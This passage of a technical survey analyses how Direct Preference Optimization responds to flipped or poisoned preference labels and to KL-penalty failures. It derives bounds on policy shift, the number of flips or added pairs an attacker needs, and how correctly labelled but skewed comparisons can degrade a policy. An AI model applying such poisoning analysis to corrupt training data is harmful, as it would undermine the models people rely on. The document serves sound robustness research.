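The reward bound does not give the size of δ for a given number of flipped labels. Yang and colleagues answer this question for log-linear policies in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Their theorems concern versions of DPO that remove or downweight some pairs, but the underlying lemmas also apply to ordinary DPO, and the bound below is derived here from those lemmas.

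If the feature vector of every response has length at most 1, the feature difference Δ of a pair has length at most 2. Each flip adds the fixed vector β · Δ to the pair's gradient. With K flips among N pairs, the mean gradient therefore changes by at most 2βK/N, whatever the parameters. It changes by that much only if all K vectors have length 2β and point the same way.

The resistance to this push comes from the curvature of the loss, whose Hessian is the average of β² · σ(m) · σ(−m) · ΔΔᵀ. Two numbers give its smallest possible value:

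- c is the smallest value of σ(m) · σ(−m) for any pair at any parameters in the region where training takes place. It is at most 0.25, which is its value at a margin of zero. A single pair with a margin of 3 brings it down to 0.045.
- λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of ΔΔᵀ. It equals the average squared feature difference along the direction in which the pairs differ least.

The curvature is then at least β² · c · λ_min in every direction in which training can move. A quadratic penalty with weight λ adds λ to it. Flips leave the curvature unchanged, since reversing the signs of m and Δ changes neither product. The parameter shift is at most the ratio of the push to the resistance:

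‖θ_flipped − θ_clean‖ ≤ (2βK/N) / (β² · c · λ_min + λ).

This holds after any number of gradient descent steps, if both runs start from the same parameters and use a small enough step size. At each step, the curvature shrinks the existing gap between the two runs by at least a fixed fraction, and the flips add at most a fixed amount. The ratio is the gap at which the two effects balance.

The policy shift, measured in KL divergence, is at most half the square of the parameter shift. This bound follows from the length limit on the features and does not depend on β.

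The bound holds for any choice of K pairs, whether they are flipped at random or chosen by an attacker. It is pessimistic for random flips because their vectors mostly point in different directions and partly cancel.

The argument fails if the curvature can fall to zero. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that both runs stay within some distance R of the reference parameters, and that the pairs differ along every direction in which training moves. They justify the first assumption on the grounds that training starts at the reference and runs for a limited time, and that the size of the parameters can be controlled. The KL penalty does not guarantee that the runs stay within R. If some direction in parameter space separates all the chosen responses from the rejected ones, the margins can grow for as long as training continues, and c has no positive lower limit. In the extreme case of a completely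 flat loss, a constant error in the gradient would widen the gap between the two runs by the same amount at every step.

The features must also stay fixed, but they change when a whole neural network is trained. Yang and colleagues leave guarantees for policies trained this way to future work.

### A worked example

The table gives the bounds for N = 10,000 pairs, K = 100 flips, c = 0.2 and λ_min = 0.01, with the same quadratic penalty on the clean and flipped runs. This value of λ_min is generous, because the eigenvalues of the average of ΔΔᵀ sum to at most 4. With 384 features, the number Yang and colleagues used in their main experiment, the smallest eigenvalue therefore can't exceed about 0.01 if training uses every direction.

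| Quadratic penalty λ | Parameter shift, β = 0.1 | Parameter shift, β = 1 | KL policy shift, β = 0.1 | KL policy shift, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.7 | 0.020 | 1.4 |

The first row is too loose to be informative. Taking c = 0.2 already limits every margin to at most 0.96 in size. If any pair has a feature difference of the full length 2, all the parameters must then lie within 0.48/β of the reference. No two policies can therefore be more than 0.96/β apart, which is 9.6 at β = 0.1 and 0.96 at β = 1, about a tenth of what the bound allows. By this test, the penalty makes the bounds useful at β = 0.1 but not at β = 1. Without a penalty, the KL bound at β = 1 is below 0.1 only if at most four of the 10,000 pairs are flipped. At β = 0.1, a single flip already gives a bound of 0.5.

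Some of this looseness reflects a real danger. With λ_min = 0.01, the squared feature differences along the weakest direction add up to 100 over the whole dataset, and 100 pairs with a difference of 1 could account for the entire sum. These might be the only pairs about food storage. If an attacker flipped all of them, no other pairs would oppose the change, and the preference learned in that direction would reverse.

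The bound is much tighter when there is only one direction. In the earlier example, where A wins 95 of 100 votes, β is 1 and one vote is flipped, the bound limits the change in the log-odds to 0.21, and the exact change is 0.19. It limits the KL divergence between the policies before and after the flip to 0.0055, and the actual divergence is 0.001.

### The two roles of β

In the table, a larger β gives a smaller bound without the quadratic penalty but a larger one with λ = 0.01. The effect of β on the influence-function estimate reversed in the same way, because the flips' contribution to the gradient scales with β and the data's contribution to the curvature scales with β², while λ stays fixed.

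For fixed c, the bound rises with β until β = √(λ/(c · λ_min)), then falls. In the example, it peaks at β = 2.2 for λ = 0.01 and at β = 0.71 for λ = 0.001. Without the quadratic penalty, λ = 0 and the bound falls as β increases, so a larger β is safer for a policy trained to its optimum. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* observes that a smaller β weakens each flip. This is also correct, because the observation concerns the gradient and the paper's loss includes a quadratic penalty.

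Stopping early has an effect similar to that of λ. After T steps of size η, the full bound is the ratio above multiplied by

1 − (1 − η · curvature)^T,

where the curvature is β² · c · λ_min + λ. When T is small, this makes the bound approximately η · T · 2βK/N, so the resistance hardly matters. In the example with no quadratic penalty, 100 steps of size 1 give a parameter bound of 0.20 at β = 0.1 and 1.8 at β = 1. The advantage of the smaller β depends on plain gradient descent, however. Adam, an optimiser commonly used for language models, rescales each gradient by the size of recent ones, so multiplying every gradient by β would barely change its steps.

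The value of c also depends on β, because the margin is β times a difference between log-ratios. If the region has a fixed radius R of 5, margins can reach 1 at β = 0.1 and 10 at β = 1, so c falls from 0.197 to 0.000045. Without a quadratic penalty, the parameter bound then loosens from about 100 to about 44,000. The table does not show this increase because it uses the same c for both values of β, which assumes that the policy moves a tenth as far when β is ten times larger. This holds in the ideal case, where the votes determine the best margin regardless of β. The protection from a larger β therefore depends on the policy staying closer to the reference, which the loss encourages but does not enforce.

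### Why a quadratic penalty is not a KL penalty

The quadratic penalty does enforce a limit. At the minimum of the penalised loss, the pull of the preference pairs exactly balances the pull of the penalty. Taking the inner product of both with the displacement θ − θ_ref gives

average of m · σ(−m) = λ · ‖θ − θ_ref‖².

Under the log-linear loss of Yang and colleagues, the trained parameters lie within √(0.278/λ) of the reference whatever the labels, because m · σ(−m) never exceeds 0.278. With λ = 0.01, the distance is at most 5.3, which limits drift to about 14 nats. As λ goes to zero, the bound grows without limit for any fixed β, and unanimous labels can move the parameters arbitrarily far from the reference.

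The two penalties also measure distance differently. Near the reference, the KL divergence is about half the squared parameter displacement, weighted by how much the features vary among the model's responses. A parameter change that barely affects those responses therefore adds almost nothing to the KL penalty, but it raises the quadratic penalty as much as any other change of the same size. A small parameter distance guarantees a small KL divergence, but the converse doesn't hold.

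The quadratic penalty stabilises the policy partly by limiting how much it learns. The table compares two penalised runs, whereas Yang and colleagues compare penalised training on flipped data with unpenalised training on clean data. For their comparison, the push in the numerator grows by up to λR, because the penalty pulls the policy away from the one that clean data alone would produce. In the example with β = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and R = 4.8, this raises the parameter bound from 0.20 to about 5.0, and the increase comes from the penalty rather than the flips. A very large λ would hold the policy so close to the reference that it would learn almost nothing from any label, right or wrong.

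### How many pairs an adversary must change

The stability argument can also run in reverse, to find how many flips an attacker needs in order to reach a chosen target policy. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang and colleagues take g†, the gradient of the clean loss at the target's parameters. The flips must cancel g† if training is to end at the target. Each flip changes the total gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least

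‖g†‖ / (2β)

flips. If the attacker can tolerate a remaining gradient of length τ, the minimum is (‖g†‖ − τ)/(2β).

Yang and colleagues conclude that a smaller β may require more flips to cancel a fixed g†. But g† is not fixed when β changes, because it is a gradient of the same loss. If the target is a distance D from the clean optimum, ‖g†‖ is at least N · D · (β² · c · λ_min + λ), with λ scaled to the average loss as before. The minimum number of flips is then at least

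N · D · (β² · c · λ_min + λ) / (2β),

which is the stability bound solved for K. In the example, moving the parameters by a distance of 1 with λ = 0.01 takes at least 501 flips at β = 0.1 and 60 at β = 1. Without the quadratic penalty, the minimum is one flip at β = 0.1 and ten at β = 1. Here again the penalty decides which value of β is safer.

A count based only on length assumes that all the flips can push in the same direction. Yang and colleagues improve on it with a quantity called coherence, the largest absolute cosine between the gradient changes from any two different pairs. If the coherence is zero, all the changes are at right angles, and 100 flips of length 2β add up to a vector of length 20β at most. With a coherence of 1, the limit is 200β. For a synthetic set of 200 random directions with a coherence of about 0.197, it would be about 91β. If ‖g†‖ − τ exceeds the limit for K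 flips, no attack can bring the gradient at the target's parameters down to τ with K flips. However, coherence depends only on the two most similar pairs, so near-duplicates in a dataset would bring it close to 1 and the improvement would disappear.

Failing the test leaves open whether an attack exists, because the available pairs may not combine to give the required gradient. Passing it rules out a small gradient at one set of parameters, but not for every policy like the target. To exclude all parameters within a distance r of the target, τ must be at least r · N · (β² + λ), because the total gradient can't change by more than that over a distance r. The test is also of little use for targets close to the clean policy, for which g† is small and the minimum may be less than one flip.

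An attacker who can write new pairs has more freedom. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study this case for log-linear DPO with a quadratic penalty. They assume that the attacker knows everything about the training setup and can produce a pair with any desired feature difference. Ignoring rounding and the attacker's tolerance, their lower bound on the number of added pairs is

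(Λ/0.278) · ‖θ† − θ_ref‖² − n,

where θ† is the target, n is the number of pairs already in the dataset, and Λ is the quadratic penalty on the summed loss, equal to N · λ in the notation for averages. The number 0.278 is the same maximum pull per pair as before. To hold the parameters at the target, all the pairs together must balance the penalty, and in the attacker's best case the n existing pairs help as much as they can.

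With n = 10,000, Λ = 100 and a target 10 units from the reference, the attacker must add at least 26,000 pairs. If the target is only 5 units away, the bound is negative and therefore vacuous. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is vacuous when the target is too close to the reference or the existing dataset is too large. They do not consider this restrictive, because an attacker's target often differs greatly from the reference. But how far away the target must be depends on the quadratic penalty. With Λ = 1, it must be more than 53 units away, and for ordinary DPO, where Λ is zero, the bound is vacuous for every target. The bound does not depend on β, so the protection they can prove comes from the quadratic penalty and not from the KL penalty.

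### DPO compared with RLHF

Nika and colleagues also compare DPO with RLHF that trains a separate reward model. They divide their lower bound on the number of pairs an attacker must add to poison DPO by an upper bound on the number needed for RLHF. If this ratio exceeds 1, an attacker provably needs more pairs to poison DPO. If it is below 1, either method could be more vulnerable, and if it is negative, the comparison is vacuous. Since the ratio grows with the distance between the target and the reference, they conclude that DPO tends to stay closer to the reference than RLHF when the attacker's target is far from it.

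The comparison depends heavily on what each method penalises. Its reward model has a linear reward with parameters ω and a quadratic penalty on ω, while its version of DPO has a quadratic penalty on θ − θ_ref. If both use the same features, the optimal policy for a reward ω has parameters θ_ref + ω/β. Substituting ω = β(θ − θ_ref) into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, apart from the penalty. Without quadratic penalties, the two methods therefore learn the same policy from any dataset, clean or poisoned, whenever a finite optimum exists. With these penalties, a penalty of Λ on the reward parameters has the same effect as a penalty of β²Λ on the policy parameters, which is a hundred times smaller than Λ at β = 0.1.

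This equivalence follows from their definitions and explains why DPO comes out as more robust. Without existing data, their ratio is 1/β², which is exactly the factor by which the two penalties differ. With existing data, the advantage is much harder to prove. For the same features, n = 10,000, Λ = 100, β = 0.1 and a target 10 units from the reference, the ratio is about 0.36, so neither method is provably safer. The ratio exceeds 1 only when the target is more than about 21.5 units from the reference.

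The equivalence also shows that β has a simpler role in this form of RLHF than in DPO, because a larger β always lowers the limit on the policy's shift. Flips change the reward parameters by an amount that doesn't depend on β, and the change in the policy parameters is that amount divided by β. In the worked example, a penalty of λ = 0.01 on the reward parameters limits the change in any reward to δ = 1.7 for every β. The resulting bound on the shift in the policy parameters is 17 at β = 0.1 and 1.7 at β = 1, compared with 0.20 and 1.7 for DPO with its own penalty. The KL bound, δ²/(2β²), is 139 at β = 0.1 and 1.4 at β = 1, which is half the square of the parameter bound.

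Nika and colleagues prove a bound for RLHF with a KL penalty that supports the same conclusion. It is an upper bound on the number of added pairs an attacker needs to reach a target. One term is proportional to β², because the attacker must create a reward large enough to overcome the penalty. Another term grows with the size of the existing dataset and does not depend on β. All of these results assume that RLHF finds the exact optimum for its learned reward, which it only approximates in practice.

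## Where the KL penalty does not hold the policy

The bounds so far depend on conditions that DPO rarely meets in practice. A real dataset usually has one label per pair and leaves out nearly every response the model could write, and the trained network cannot represent every reward. As a result, the policy can move much further than one would expect from β, or in the wrong direction.

### One vote counts as certainty

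Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that the policy can move far from the reference when one response wins every comparison. In their example, two responses, A and B, each have a probability of one half under the reference policy, and A always wins. The optimal policy gives B a probability of zero even when β is very large, although a large β is meant to keep the policy close to the reference.

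People are rarely unanimous about which response is better, but a small sample of votes can make them look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer response A to response B, three randomly chosen voters will all agree 52% of the time. With only one vote, the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability, and that response will be A 20% of the time.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) extend the argument to whole datasets in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own parameter. For any β above zero, every global minimum of the DPO loss then has an infinite margin on every pair. The assumption of separate parameters is the weak point, because a language model uses the same parameters for all pairs, so fitting one pair limits how closely it can fit others. Fisch and colleagues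 reply that real policies have billions of parameters and most pairs have only one label or a few, so the model can come close to fitting each label independently.

They also write that β can limit the speed at which training approaches this degenerate solution, but not the solution itself. The size of the effect is easy to work out for one pair whose responses have separate parameters. Under plain gradient descent with steps of size 1, the difference d between the two log-ratios takes about

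(e^(βd) + βd − 1) / (2β²)

steps to reach. A difference of 1 takes about ten steps at β = 0.1 and one or two at β = 1. But a difference of 10 takes about 136 steps at β = 0.1 and 11,000 at β = 1, and a difference of 20 takes about 420 and 240 million. A large β is thus a strong brake on large movements, provided that somebody stops the training.

In practice, therefore, early stopping rather than the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention it as a way to curb the overfitting. It is a less reliable limit than the penalty seemed to be, because the final distance depends on the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the optimiser as well as on β. Their experiment shows how it can fail. They trained policies over three responses, A, B and C, on three comparisons in which A beat both B and C, and B beat C.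 After 18,000 steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on A for every value of β they tried. They used Adam, which rescales shrinking gradients and so undoes much of the slowing.

### Losses with a finite target

The remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose is identity preference optimisation (IPO). DPO's objective rewards the log-odds of winning a comparison, which have no upper limit. IPO rewards the probability of winning, which stops at one. Let h be the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The IPO loss for a pair is, up to a constant factor,

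(h − 1/(2β))².

Training raises h when it is below 1/(2β) and lowers it when it is above. This target is 5 at β = 0.1 and 0.5 at β = 1. When a pair has many votes and a share q of them goes to A, the best value of h for A over B is (2q − 1)/(2β). The table gives the resulting probability of A when A and B are the only responses and the reference policy gives them equal probability.

| Votes for A | Loss | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
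|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | DPO | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 80% | IPO | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 100% | DPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% | IPO | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

β works for DPO as long as some votes disagree, and stops working when none do. For IPO it works in both cases. Flipping the only label on a pair moves IPO's target from 1/(2β) to −1/(2β), a shift of 10 at β = 0.1, where DPO's optimum would jump from plus infinity to minus infinity. With many votes, IPO's optimum changes at a rate of 1/β as q changes, whereas DPO's rate is 4/β at an even split and grows towards unanimity.

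The drawback is that IPO barely distinguishes strong preferences from overwhelming ones. At β = 0.1, raising a preference from 99% to 99.99% increases the optimal log-ratio difference by 46 under DPO but by only 0.1 under IPO. IPO also gives a single label the same target whether the chosen answer was slightly better or the rejected one was nonsense. If the reference policy favours the worse response by 30 nats, as in an earlier example, IPO at β = 0.1 offsets only 5 of them. The squared loss also puts no limit on the size of a pair's gradient, so a wrongly labelled pair far from its target gets more weight than it ever could under DPO.

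Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that their objective, IPO, has a single minimum if the compared responses cover everything the reference policy can write. They tested it only on toy problems with three or four responses, where it stayed near the reference as β rose. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with several losses. IPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 20.4% on AlpacaEval 2, against 25.1% for DPO. This comparison tested general quality with ordinary labels, so it doesn't contradict the claim about control, but it suggests that control reduces quality. The experiments on changed losses cover how IPO performs when labels are wrong.

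Fisch and colleagues propose reward-model distillation, which also gives each pair a finite target, but one that varies between pairs. They first train an explicit reward model on the preferences and use it to score both responses. Then they train the policy with a squared loss so that the difference between its implicit rewards, β · h, matches the difference between the two scores. IPO is equivalent to distillation from a reward model that scores every chosen response exactly half a point above the rejected one. A trained reward model can score one pair 0.1 apart and another 4 apart, and because it learns from all the pairs at once, one flipped label among many similar pairs changes its scores only a little.

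The targets stay finite only because people regularise reward models or stop training them early. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suspect that this also makes ordinary RLHF more robust than theory predicts, because an underfitted reward model gives finite rewards, which the KL penalty can counteract. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it loses this benefit.

Distillation passes the reward model's errors on to the policy. To guard against this, Fisch and colleagues also use a family of reward models, all reasonably consistent with the labels, and maximise the policy's improvement under the least favourable one. This is called pessimism because the method assumes a low value where the data leave the reward uncertain. Suppose two reward models both score A above B, but one scores C at +3 and the other at −3. A policy that favours C does badly under the second model, so the method favours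 A. It protects against flipped labels only if at least one member of the family still resembles the clean reward, so an attacker can defeat it by shifting every member the same way.

Plain distillation provably has the same solution as the RLHF objective if the set of unlabelled responses is diverse enough, which is a demanding condition. The pessimistic version amounts to distillation with an added KL term. In experiments, the distilled policies performed about as well as DPO and IPO when the preference data were unbiased, and significantly better when the data were biased.

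### Responses that nobody compared

The DPO loss depends only on the policy's probabilities for responses in the dataset. If both log-ratios in a pair fall by the same amount, the margin and the loss do not change, but the lost probability moves to other responses. Fisch and colleagues show that, in their setting, a policy is a global minimum of the loss whenever it assigns zero probability to the rejected responses and any nonzero probability to the chosen ones. Such a policy can place nearly all its probability on text that no annotator saw.

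Song and colleagues build a counterexample with three responses that needs no infinite rewards. The reference policy gives the third response zero probability, so the dataset never contains it. The trained policy's implicit reward is too low by 0.1 on each of the first two responses, with rewards scaled so that Z = 1. This reward is accurate by the usual standard of supervised learning, and the error cancels from the margin between the two responses. But an implicit reward is β times a log-ratio, so the error multiplies both probabilities by exp(−0.1/β). Together the two responses lose 9.5% of the total probability at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1. The lost probability all goes to the third response, which makes the drift from the reference policy infinite.

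A language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so the policy's KL divergence from the reference stays finite, but it can still be very large. If the third response has a reference probability of e^(−200), which is ordinary for a paragraph of text, moving 9.5% of the probability to it produces a divergence of 19 nats, and moving 63% produces 126.

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that the counterexample shows only that such a policy exists, not that DPO would ever return it. The objection has force because, if each response has its own parameter, gradient descent raises the chosen response's parameter, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged, so the third response's share of the probability shrinks. Probability moves to unseen text only when responses share parameters,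 as they do in a language model. The resulting falls in the probability of chosen responses should be grouped with the effects of changing those responses' text.

Song and colleagues generalise the example into a condition they call global coverage. It requires a constant C such that no policy in the class makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. Under this condition, the gap between DPO's policy and the optimum, measured by reward minus the KL penalty, is at most proportional to C times the square root of the error in the implicit reward. They prove that without the condition no guarantee is possible for either DPO or IPO. For the paragraph with a reference probability of e^(−200), C could be as large as e^200, so the bound would still hold but be too loose to be useful.

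RLHF needs less coverage than DPO. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, which engineers can enforce by clipping them, the optimal policy drifts at most 2R/β from the reference policy. RLHF then needs coverage only of the policies within that distance, and its guarantee has the same form as DPO's with a smaller constant. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats, which still allows the policy to change a great deal.

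### Penalties that act outside the data

The direct fix is to restore the missing KL term, as Song and colleagues do in hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). At each step, HyPO computes the usual DPO loss on labelled pairs, then samples new responses from the current policy and uses them to estimate and reduce its drift from the reference policy. These responses need neither labels nor a reward model. The method would inherit RLHF's guarantee if it set a hard limit on drift, but the algorithm instead uses a penalty whose weight has to be tuned.

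They tested it on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with summaries, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The drop in drift is much larger than the variation between seeds. The smaller model's win rates are less certain, because both have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. When Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five epochs instead of one, HyPO also kept the policy closer to the reference than DPO did. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO beat DPO by 2.3 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, DPO lowered the model's average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09.

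These summaries are at most 53 tokens long, so even HyPO's drift is at least half a nat per token. The inequality from the previous section no longer limits policy shift once drift reaches half a nat for the whole response, and HyPO's drift is far more than that. HyPO is also less convenient than DPO because the model has to generate text during training.

A simpler idea is to add an ordinary fine-tuning term to the DPO loss that raises the probability of responses drawn from the reference policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that this combination can fail when data coverage is poor, unless the set of available policies is convex (any mixture of two policies is also available), which it isn't for language models.

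They also argue, more fundamentally, that the KL divergence is the wrong penalty, even for a method that computes it properly. It grows only with the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, weighted by how often the policy produces the response. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million and the policy produces it 1% of the time. This response adds only 0.09 nats to the KL divergence, even though the data contain almost no information about it.

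The χ² divergence weighs such cases more heavily. It is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y)² / π_ref(y) − 1,

and the same response contributes 100 to it. The sum is also the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own responses, which is precisely the coefficient that measures how well the reference data cover a policy. Penalising χ² therefore penalises poor coverage directly.

The method of Huang and colleagues, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), mixes this penalty with the KL one and alters a single line of DPO. For a penalty of β times the KL divergence plus half the χ² divergence, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

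r(x, y) = β · (ρ + log ρ) + a constant for the prompt, where ρ = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x).

DPO has only log ρ in the bracket, without the added ρ. That added term hardly matters near the reference policy, but it dominates when a response has become many times more likely. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores the one-in-a-million response one point above everything else, and β is 0.1. Its probability rises by a factor of about 22,000, to 2%, under the KL penalty, but only by a factor of 9 under the mixed penalty. If the reward of a rare response is wrong by δ, and δ is well above β, the error can multiply the response's probability by about exp(δ/β) under the KL penalty and by only about δ/β under the mixed penalty.

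Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data χPO needs to compete with a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy alone. For methods without pessimism, the requirement typically depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class. The proof assumes bounded rewards, labels from the Bradley-Terry model, and pairs in which the reference policy wrote both responses. The guarantee concerns reward, so it doesn't limit how far apart policies trained on clean and flipped labels can be. They also prove that no method can have a guarantee of this kind if preferences can take any form, including circular ones.

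χPO doesn't cure unanimity by itself either. The bracket still contains a logarithm, so unless something else limits the margin, the loss on a single pair keeps falling as the rejected response's probability goes to zero. As for experiments, the comparison with DPO in the paper is on one task, TL;DR summarisation, so the case for χPO is mainly the theorem.

### A wrong order that the average hides

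Even an exact KL penalty with the true reward can leave a particular pair in the wrong order. By the formula for the optimal policy,

log(π*(y_w)/π*(y_l)) = log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) + (r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β.

If the reference policy favours the worse response by a log-probability margin greater than the reward gap divided by β, the optimal policy also favours that response. The penalty is working as intended here, because moving further from the reference would increase the penalty term by more than it increased the expected reward.

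The KL divergence is also nearly insensitive to individual pairs. Suppose that the reference policy gives the better response a probability of one in a million and the worse one a probability of one in ten thousand. Raising the better response to two in ten thousand reverses their order and adds about 0.0009 nats to the divergence. Two policies can therefore be almost identical by this measure and still rank two rare responses differently. If those are the only two responses about how long eggs keep, a user who asks about eggs may get a different answer even though the policy has barely changed overall.

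Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue that this breaks the equivalence between DPO and RLHF, and conclude that the two methods optimise the same objective only if the optimal policy ranks every pair in the dataset correctly. In an appendix, they clarify that DPO's algebra holds whichever way the optimal policy ranks a pair. They attribute the difference between the methods to DPO's loss, which keeps pushing the margin up without limit, while the RLHF optimum is finite.

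This is the unanimity problem again, and it equally affects pairs that the reference policy ranks correctly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF share an optimum whenever the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimum, even if the reference ranks some pairs in the wrong order. The claimed condition on the reference policy is therefore too strong, but the practical worry behind it is sound, because DPO's loss on a pair becomes small once the policy has moved far enough from the reference towards the preferred response, whichever response the reference ranked higher.

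If the reference policy gives the rejected response a log-probability 47 nats higher than the chosen response, the trained policy must reach an implicit reward margin of 4.7 at β = 0.1 before the two are equally probable. By then the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.009, so the last part of the change is slow. Many pairs may stall just before the chosen response becomes more probable.

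The share of pairs at risk is hard to estimate because it depends on the scale of the rewards. Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured the condition on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1 and found that the optimal policy would rank 45.5% of pairs wrongly. In their data the reward gap divided by β averages 0.20, which implies an average gap of 0.02. On the Bradley-Terry scale that would be a preference of only 50.5%, so the rewards were probably never on that scale. The reference policy's log-probability differences have a standard deviation of 47, much of which may reflect response length. If those differences are roughly normally distributed and the true reward gaps were about 3, the optimal policy would still rank about a quarter of pairs wrongly.

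The proposed repair, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), subtracts γ · (1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l)) from the margin inside the DPO loss, where γ is a setting, so that the policy has to move further before a pair counts as learned. A large enough γ provably makes the optimal policy rank every pair in the dataset as labelled. For whole responses, the formula gives impractically large values, since 1/π_ref for a paragraph can be e^200, so any working version must rescale it.

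CPO scored 26.6% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, against 25.1% for DPO, and 32.6% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, against 28.9% for DPO. The gap widened after the reference policy was deliberately degraded by fine-tuning on rejected responses from 20% of the data. DPO then scored 17.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and CPO 27.6%, but a different judge was used, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

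CPO guarantees that the policy ranks every pair as labelled, including pairs whose labels have been flipped. It is designed to overcome the reference policy's resistance to a label, but that resistance is sometimes the only protection against a wrong label. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adherence to the data may amplify its biases, and suggest a smaller γ where the labels are doubtful.

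### Rewards that the policy cannot represent

The derivation of DPO also assumes that the policy can take any form. Gopalan and colleagues examine policy classes with a limited number of parameters, which can express only some implicit rewards. Among these, DPO finds the reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, with each comparison weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The result depends on these weights unless the policy class can express the true reward.

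Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can favour B only by disfavouring A. Every response is well covered, and the labels are unlimited in number and follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Gopalan and colleagues analyse large values of β, while the table shows the same example at β = 1.

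| Comparisons in the data | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Equal numbers of each | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| Almost all A with C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |

In the last row, DPO has correctly learned that A beats C. It can fit this preference only by raising θ, which suppresses B, the best of the three responses. The policy ends up worse than it started, although every label is correct. If the other two comparisons are equally common, training makes the policy worse at any β when A against C makes up more than about 65% of the data. A larger β only reduces how far the policy moves. At β = 10, the average reward in the last row falls to 1.97 instead of 1.85.

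An attacker could therefore do damage by adding correctly labelled comparisons of one kind, which no check of the labels would catch. A defence that drops suspicious pairs could accidentally cause the same imbalance. The example proves that this failure is possible, but it gives little indication of how common the failure is in language models, which are far more flexible than a policy with one parameter.

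Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the implicit reward during training. These variables can absorb only the parts of the reward that, to a first approximation, do not affect the policy RLHF would choose. In the example, the rewards (2, 3, 1) split into −½ · (1, −1, 0), which the policy can express, and (2.5, 2.5, 1), which the auxiliary variables absorb. The policy then moves towards B whatever the mixture of comparisons, provided each occurs often enough, and reaches an average reward of about 2.2 at β = 1. The argument relies on the policy staying close to the reference, where its implicit rewards are nearly linear in the parameters. They report that, on real preference data, AuxDPO consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

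More parameters would also fix this kind of misfit, but they can't fix the misfit that arises when no set of rewards can reproduce the preferences. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. If rewards can reproduce the preferences, then for any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero, because the reward differences cancel. Wills and colleagues call the average square of this sum the triangle-curl, and prove that it is zero exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. Their bound on DPO's excess loss has one term for the limits of the network, which shrinks as the network grows, and one for the triangle-curl, which does not. They also prove that, if the log-odds are bounded, the excess loss can't fall below a multiple of the triangle-curl.

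Random label flips create this obstruction. In the earlier example of three responses, flipping 10% of the labels changes the sum of the log-odds around the triangle from zero to 0.94.

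## Changing the text of the chosen or rejected response

Editing a response can change what DPO learns even if the preference label is still correct, because the model trains on different text. The effect depends less on how many words change than on which differences remain between the two responses.

### Which tokens carry the margin

A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and so is its log-ratio. Let ℓ_t(y) be the log of token t's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The margin is

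m = β · (Σ_t ℓ_t(y_w) − Σ_t ℓ_t(y_l)).

If both responses begin with the same tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel exactly in the margin and its gradient. After the first difference, the terms for words that the responses share cancel only approximately, because the text before those words differs.

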